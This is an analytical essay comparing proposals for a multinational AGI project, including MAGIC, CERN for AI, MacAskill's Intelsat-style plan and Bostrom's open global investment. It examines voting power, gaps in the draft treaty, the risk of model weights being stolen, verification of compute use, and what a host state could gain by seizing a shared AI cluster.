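In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, keep its facility highly secure and share the benefits. Companies could continue to build narrower systems.

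A monopoly would remove the pressure to race, so researchers who found a dangerous flaw could stop to fix it without worrying that a competitor would overtake them. But it would also make seizure much more valuable, because a host that took over MAGIC would have the world's only advanced AI project. MAGIC would be one more competitor without the ban, but the three authors did not try to show that governments would accept the ban or to work out the laws needed to enforce it.

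"CERN for AI" is a looser label that covers several different proposals. In 2024 Daan Juijn and colleagues proposed a European version as a way for the EU to gain influence over AI. Other versions would have Western allies, or all countries, build AGI together. A more modest version would do only safety research, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* treats this version as a separate idea.

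In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) writes that a joint laboratory would be fairer than an American government project and might be more acceptable to other great powers. But he expects it to be slow to set up, need enormous public funding and struggle to keep up with private companies.

Secrecy would be another problem. CERN publishes its physics, so it matters little if a visiting scientist takes results home. An AGI laboratory would have to stop staff from many countries, some with diplomatic protection, from taking its methods or model weights. Supporters could limit membership to close allies, but a smaller group would be less fair and less appealing to rivals.

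A joint laboratory alone would not end competition either. Bostrom doubts that any version governments could agree on now would be large enough to have a commanding lead. Member governments would also need to stop their own companies and agencies from building frontier AI, and he sees little sign that they are willing to.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

In March 2025 Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group, suggested Intelsat, the early satellite network, as a model. They thought AGI would be used mainly for business, so a commercial precedent would fit it better than a physics laboratory or the Manhattan Project. Intelsat also gave allied members some influence while leaving the United States with most of the control, which Hadshar and MacAskill considered essential to getting American agreement.

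Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledged that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites did. They also pointed out that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which could give the allies more bargaining power. They did not claim that a multinational project was the right approach, or that Intelsat was clearly a better model than CERN.

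Writing for Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill turned the idea into a detailed plan with nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes many of those chips, but MacAskill left it out of the founders to make it easier for China to join later.

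The founders would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission. Non-members that followed the same rule would get a share of the equity and limited access to the models. Countries that broke it would lose access to AI-related trade.

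### How much power the United States would have

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries would have votes, in proportion to their equity.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would always have. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include what values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

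The requirement for two-thirds of the votes would not restrain the United States at first. The founders hold only 67% of the equity. If nobody else can vote, the American 52 points are 78% of the total, well over two-thirds. The share falls as other countries gain voting equity:

| Countries with votes | Points that carry votes | American share | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
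| The nine founders | 67 | 78% | None |
| Founders and buyers of 11 points | 78 | 67% | None |
| Founders and buyers of all 23 points on sale | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| The same, if the reserved 10% also carries votes | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself until countries outside the founding group held more than 11 points. Those countries could not get that many if the reserved equity carried no votes and companies bought 12 or more of the 23 points on sale.

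In the meantime, only the founder count would restrain the United States. The country would need the support of at least five of its eight partners for a major decision, so any four could block one, even if they had invested very little. The eight could not pass anything without the United States, because they and all other countries together would have at most 48% of the votes.

This is a stronger check than the allies had in Intelsat's early years, when Britain, France and West Germany could not block a decision even together. But it covers only a list of major decisions. The list leaves out the annual budget, for example, so the United States could probably set that alone.

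### What the draft treaty leaves out

The plain-English draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's paper omits the founder count and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. If governments signed it, the United States could make every major decision alone from the first day, including which AI company to hire, which countries were following the rules, and whether to amend the treaty.

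MacAskill presents the draft as a more detailed version of the plan, so the omission is probably an oversight. It would be a serious one, because the founder count is the allies' only effective vote until many more countries have invested.

The draft treaty has other gaps. MacAskill's plan would put half of the data centres in the United States. The treaty would put the other half in "a Founding Member country or countries", which could also mean the United States. The treaty also omits two technical safeguards in the plan: off switches at the data centres, and encryption that splits control of the model weights among the founders.

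The plan gives board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, so the smallest founders may not have one. If the eight allies divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%. The founder count would then need to work outside the board, and neither text explains how.

### Who could unlock or stop the model

Under MacAskill's plan, any six founders could unlock the encrypted weights. The United States would need five partners, which would make it harder for the country to take the model for itself. But six of the eight allies could unlock the weights without the United States.

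That conflicts with the voting rule. Releasing the weights is a major decision, so the United States could veto it, but it could not stop six allies from releasing them anyway. If those allies hosted much of the other half of the data centres, they would also have chips to run the model on.

The founders could require the American part of the key every time the model is unlocked. This would match the voting rules, so the allies would lose no power that those rules gave them. But if the United States broke the agreement and seized the sites on its territory, the other members could not unlock the model to continue the work on their own.

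The off switches are meant to deter an American takeover. But if each founder's leader could use one alone, a small member could halt the whole project, even though blocking a major decision takes four founders. Bostrom suggests requiring several countries to act together to use them.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A note in Forethought's newsletter version describes an alternative suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would limit the harm one member could do, but it would also leave the allies with much less power to stop the United States. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their equity, the eight allies together could destroy only 22% of them.

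### Objections to MacAskill's plan

The United States has the largest AI clusters and most of the leading companies, so it is not obvious why it would share control. MacAskill argues that its partners could offer money, skilled people and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or help China. He concedes that many of these threats seem far-fetched today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close and fear losing all influence.

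That belief could also make the project harder to agree on, because an American government that expected AGI soon would have more reason to want it for itself and less time to negotiate a treaty. MacAskill suggests that the other countries form a bloc before approaching the United States. This would strengthen their position only if they could resist separate American offers.

The nine founders also represent a small part of the world's population. MacAskill calls the arrangement unjust but thinks it may be the best available, assuming that no project can succeed without the United States and that the United States would refuse a smaller role.

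MacAskill also worries that a project run by governments would make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies, and might concentrate power more. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the plan, partly because of a lower estimate of how explosively AI would advance by improving its own software, and partly because companies might make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says Forethought does not plan to continue most of this work.

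### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom's proposal would leave AGI development to private companies and let people and governments around the world buy their shares. It could involve one company or several. In an example with a single American company, even rival governments could buy shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20%. Some shares would carry 1,000 votes and others one, so founders or countries that accepted common safety rules could have more influence than ordinary investors.

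The main advantage is speed, because company law already exists, investors would provide much of the money, and the industry would need to change less than under a treaty. Bostrom also argues that wide ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Ownership of the world's shares has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of 0.96.

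The difference is modest, and it depends on who could afford to invest. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares for them. The calculation also compares the model only with American nationalisation, and a project owned by many governments could spread its benefits more evenly than the stock market does.

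The host government would remain the greatest danger to investors. It could nationalise the company, tax away its profits or forbid it to sell its best models abroad. Bostrom proposes that the host promise, preferably in a treaty, not to expropriate the company. The company would also put some data centres and model weights in other countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promises. Some data centres could have switches that shut them down unless enough countries regularly sent a signal to continue.

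Bostrom places more weight on a political safeguard, share ownership by wealthy and powerful Americans, who would then have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Multinational companies sometimes protect themselves the same way in risky countries, by taking on prominent local families as investors.

That might protect the company without protecting its foreign shareholders. The government could freeze a hostile state's dividends, as France froze Iran's, while leaving American investors alone. It could also let foreigners keep their dividends but deny them the technology. Bostrom accepts that countries such as China would therefore continue their own projects, and claims only that a financial stake might make those projects somewhat less urgent.

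Private ownership could also make later reforms harder. Two German companies that owned a third of Urenco blocked security rules that all three governments supported. Bostrom wants strong protection for investors' property, which could give an AI company's shareholders grounds to resist new safety rules. The model allows the host to regulate the company, vet its staff and stop unsafe products, but other governments would depend on the host to do so.

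Some critics object that the model would make the founders and early investors of companies they believe have made AI more dangerous enormously wealthy. Governments could tax those gains without abandoning the model, as long as the taxes stopped short of confiscation. But most of the tax would normally go to the country where the company is based, which gives other countries a reason to prefer an "Intelsat for AGI", whose treaty could exempt their profits from American tax.

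## Where does the comparison with AI clusters fail?

A frontier AI cluster is like an enrichment plant in some ways that help outsiders control it. It is a large site that nobody can move quickly, it needs a lot of electricity, and few companies can make its essential parts. Belfield (2025) therefore compares AI training to uranium enrichment in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield considers CERN, ITER and the space station poor comparisons because they have little military use.

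The main difference is what the facilities produce. A country has a fixed amount of enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it without limit and use it for almost anything.

### What each restraint relied on

| Restraint | Example | What made it work | Would a cluster have this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Intelsat | The largest member needed the others' earth stations | No, the host could run the chips alone |
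| Immunity | CERN | The hosts had little to gain by seizure | No, once finished weights were on the site |
| Black boxes | Urenco's American plant | Centrifuges are very hard to copy | Yes for chips, no for weights |
| Mutual dependence | Space station | Each side could soon deprive the other of something essential | Only if the founders built it in |
| Returns to members | ESA and CERN | Members could safely share work or results | Only in part, because access to a model can reveal its abilities |

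If an AI consortium voted to stop a training run, the host could keep the chips running. A member abroad with a copy of the weights could likewise ignore a vote on how to use them.

Immunity would also protect an AI cluster less than it protects the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The fuel bank is fairly safe there because Kazakhstan has no centrifuges to enrich the uranium further. A cluster's founders could not choose a host that was unable to use the model, because the chips that run it would be in the same building as its weights.

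Black boxes would work well for chips, since a state can own many chips without being able to make them. They would not protect a model's weights, which a thief can copy without understanding how the model works.

### Copying the weights

A model with two trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about nine hours, or under an hour at ten times that speed. The owner might not notice a copy being made, because the original would still be there.

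One defence is to limit how much data can leave the site, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the file in this example would take 400 days to copy out. Users would still get answers, because text takes up little space and compresses well. The limit could stop a hacker or a member abroad, but a host that controlled the building could remove the limit or carry out the drives.

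The thief would also need chips, but about 50 Nvidia H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold this model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A stolen model could therefore run at a site far too small for satellites to find, though it would serve few users.

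A customer can acquire some of a model's abilities without the weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. According to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), the US National Security Agency, the cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI say that Chinese AI companies are doing this to American frontier models. A consortium that gave its members access to a model would therefore also give them material for training their own, whereas a country that buys reactor fuel does not learn from it how to make centrifuges.

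### A product with many uses

Urenco's founders could ban weapons-grade uranium for bombs because inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment level, but an AI model has no equivalent property. Bostrom expects advanced AI to help armed forces with planning, logistics, drones, research and cyber operations, even if nobody designed it for military use. Many of these tasks have close civilian equivalents, so a model that plans deliveries for a supermarket could also plan them for an army.

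A list of banned uses would probably miss some that nobody had thought of yet. The founders could instead approve users and purposes in advance and record what members asked the model to do. That could work for requests sent to a shared cluster, but not for a copy of the model that a member ran on its own computers.

Even one member's civilian use of the cluster could worry the others. Bostrom points out that if AI made one country's economy grow much faster than the rest, its military power would probably grow too. Members might therefore quarrel over how much computing time each received, even if they all used it peacefully.

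### Private ownership

When Intelsat began, the US government had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled all the rockets that its members could use. Forethought notes that almost all AI chips, by contrast, are privately owned. States that wanted a frontier cluster would have to build one, buy one or hire a company that had one.

Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need a data centre that draws five gigawatts, about four times as much as the computing hardware at Colossus 2. Building it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

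The United States might be able to take control of computing power without buying it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. The government could use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

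An American host might use the same law to redirect the chips in a shared cluster without sending in soldiers. This inference suggests that a host agreement would need to rule out compulsory orders as well as physical entry.

### Treaties and the pace of AI

Intelsat's founders agreed on interim terms in two years. Forethought attributes this speed to American haste, the small number of parties and the decision to leave hard questions for later. The permanent terms came into force more than eight years after the interim ones.

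MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought also starts with interim terms, which favour the United States and could last until 2045 or until five years after the creation of AGI, whichever came first. They would therefore apply during the years when control of the project mattered most. At Intelsat, the allies could wait for better terms because early control did not give the United States a permanent advantage over them.

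How much time governments have depends on how fast AI advances. In March 2025, Forethought warned that there would be little time to set up a joint project if AGI arrived within five years. Two years of talks could still fit into that period, but Intelsat waited more than five years for its permanent terms.

A committee would also have difficulty managing a rapid advance in AI. Bostrom compares such an advance to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgement because events move faster than anyone can write rules. Urenco's Joint Committee usually meets twice a year. An AI consortium might have to let a few managers make urgent decisions, which would make the members' votes matter less.

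### Inspection of AI workloads

No international body inspects AI clusters as the IAEA inspects enrichment plants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that rules in the EU, the United States and Britain relied on companies' own figures for the computing power they used, and that none of the three had an independent technical way to check those figures.

Researchers have many ideas for inspections but few finished tools. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI research, some of which are not ready to use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic even if the two sides do not trust the same chips. Inspectors would still need to work out from the record whether the activity had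 followed the rules.

A power meter can show that a site is busy, but it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. According to Ansari, software that also uses signals such as network traffic has identified training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the chips were training a model, not what the model was for.

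Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

A jointly owned cluster would be easier to inspect than all the chips in the world, because the members would know where it was and could make access a condition of their funding. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system with on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors would also repeat some of the declared work to check that it gave the same result. If they were still unsure what the chips were doing, the operator would switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically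 sufficient but do not address whether governments would accept it.

Ansari argues that inspection equipment need not be unbreakable if it reliably shows signs of tampering. The IAEA works on the same principle. But like the IAEA's inspectors, such equipment could reveal a seizure but not prevent it.

Inspectors would have much more trouble finding a secret second cluster. Epoch AI found the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it traced 15.7 million to their owners. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. A member would struggle to hide a cluster the size of Colossus 2 but could hide one large enough to run a stolen model.

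### Chip supply as a source of dependence

The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and leads in packaging them with memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls, by contrast, has between six and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield.

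This gives several of America's allies leverage, but Forethought warns that they could lose it if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to develop AGI. The allies would therefore have the most influence before the cluster was finished.

If a host seized the finished cluster, suppliers could refuse to sell the host more chips. The chips already installed would keep working, as centrifuges do. But if the largest clusters elsewhere kept doubling in size every seven months, they would be eight times as large after 21 months. Falling behind would matter more to an AI project than to a weapons programme, because an old bomb can still destroy a city. Cutting off the host's chip supply would not help the other members, however, if the host gained a decisive advantage within the first year.

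The founders could also create a dependence that took effect much sooner. Ansari describes a proposed chip that can do only a limited amount of work before it needs a new licence. If each licence lasted a few days, the other members could stop a seized cluster within days by refusing to renew its licences. Belfield describes a related idea in which chips would not start a frontier training run until every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature.

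These locks could give the other members the kind of hold over an AI host that Russia and the United States have over each other on the space station. But nobody has built a working version of the meters the locks would need, and a host would physically possess the chips and have time to look for weaknesses. If the United States were the host, the leading chip designer would be subject to American law, so the other members would need to check the locks themselves.

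### Seizure after a day, a month and a year

Three hypothetical hosts each seize a shared facility. The first, which has competent engineers but no nuclear weapons, seizes an enrichment plant as large as Urenco's in New Mexico. The second, France, seizes its side of CERN. The third seizes an AI cluster that is running a finished model, with no locks on the chips and the weights in usable form.

| Time since seizure | Enrichment plant | CERN | AI cluster |
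|---|---|---|---|
| A day | Working centrifuges and a stock of reactor fuel | Buildings, equipment and part of the ring | A working model, and perhaps copies elsewhere |
| A month | Enough weapons-grade uranium for at least one bomb | An idle collider | All the chips working for the host |
| A year | Enough for dozens of bombs | Large bills and a dispute with Switzerland | An ageing model, or a much better one |

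The uranium amounts are calculated from Holdren's figures. The engineers' success in reconnecting the centrifuges is an inference. So is everything in the table about CERN and the AI cluster, since nobody has seized either kind of facility.

At the enrichment plant, the host has no weapons material on the first day because the centrifuges are still connected to make fuel. About three weeks after reconnecting 1% of them, it could have enough material for a gun-type bomb.

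If the host used a tenth of the plant for a year, it could turn about 560 tonnes of natural uranium into enough enriched uranium for about 48 such bombs. A plant of this size normally uses that much natural uranium in less than a month. The host would also have to turn the enriched uranium into metal and build the weapons, and other governments might attack the plant before the host finished.

France would gain almost nothing at CERN, because it could already read the published results and could not run the ring without Switzerland.

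A host that seized an AI cluster could use it immediately. On the first day it could keep the model running, block the other members' access and copy the weights to another site. Over the next month it could give the model military tasks or train it further on its own data. Foreign staff might leave or refuse to help, but the host could use local engineers who already knew the system. With enough warning, the staff might delete the weights before the police arrived.

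The value of the seized cluster after a year is much harder to predict. If the largest site elsewhere had doubled in size every seven months, it would be more than three times as large as the seized one, and the stolen model would probably be out of date.

But the host might have used the model to develop a better one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI makes growth accelerate, a small lead will become proportionally larger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The host's gain would therefore depend mainly on how much the seized model could speed up AI research.

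The other members would have weeks to respond at the enrichment plant, but perhaps only hours at the cluster. Nephew and Clawson's advice about centrifuges in Iran also applies here, so the members of an AI consortium should assume that the host could take any usable weights stored at the cluster.

Encrypting the model's weights would limit what the host could gain by seizing the site. If the other members held essential parts of the key and the weights were locked at the time, the host would get the chips but not the shared model. It could still load its own model onto the chips. The host would also gain less of an advantage if the other members had working copies of the shared model abroad, but each copy could also be stolen or misused.

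### Would more partners make theft likelier or abuse harder?

One argument for having few partners is that a thief needs only one weak point. A. Q. Khan got access to Urenco's technology through a Dutch subcontractor, so British and German security could not have stopped him. Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could keep its methods and models secret if its staff came from many countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists the exposure of sensitive information among the risks of cooperation between rivals. Close allies would probably guard one another's secrets more carefully, but each would still add people and networks to protect.

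The risk of theft could grow quickly as more members keep copies of the weights. In an invented example, if nine members each kept a full copy, and each copy had a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 37%. This assumes the thefts are independent.

Companies working alone are also exposed. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* cites assessments that put both companies at or below level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level three may be enough to stop ordinary criminals but not the most skilled state hackers. Former White House official Brianna Rosen says better protection would mean isolating systems and restricting staff access, which could slow development. A consortium could require these measures, but its members would first have to agree on them.

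The case for more partners starts from the danger that one government, or a few people within it, might misuse the AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, whereas a small group with highly advanced AI might manage without them. If AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials who could refuse to take part, foreign partners might provide some of the lost resistance.

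MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to resist such abuse. Each government would fear losing its power to the others, so it would demand checks on them. And even if one democratic leader wanted to become a dictator, most of the others probably would not.

Secrecy also makes it easier for a government to avoid scrutiny. Bostrom notes that only a handful of leaders in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice president. A government would find it harder to hide a project from partners whose own staff worked there, but those partners could prevent abuse only if they could also stop the machines.

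The risk of theft would depend as much on how the members stored the weights as on how many members there were. Suppose nine members each held one part of an encryption key, and any six parts could unlock the weights. If each part independently had a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, a thief would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting at least six. In practice the risk would be higher, because one software flaw could expose several members at once. The weights would also be vulnerable whenever the cluster unlocked them to run the model.

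If every partner held a full copy of the model weights, each new partner would make theft more likely. A consortium could instead encrypt the weights and divide the key among its partners. As it added partners, it could raise the number of parts needed to unlock the weights, so a thief would have to steal from more of them. This would also stop any one government from unlocking the stored weights alone, but a host could still seize a model that was already running. To prevent that, the members might need to add locks to the chips.
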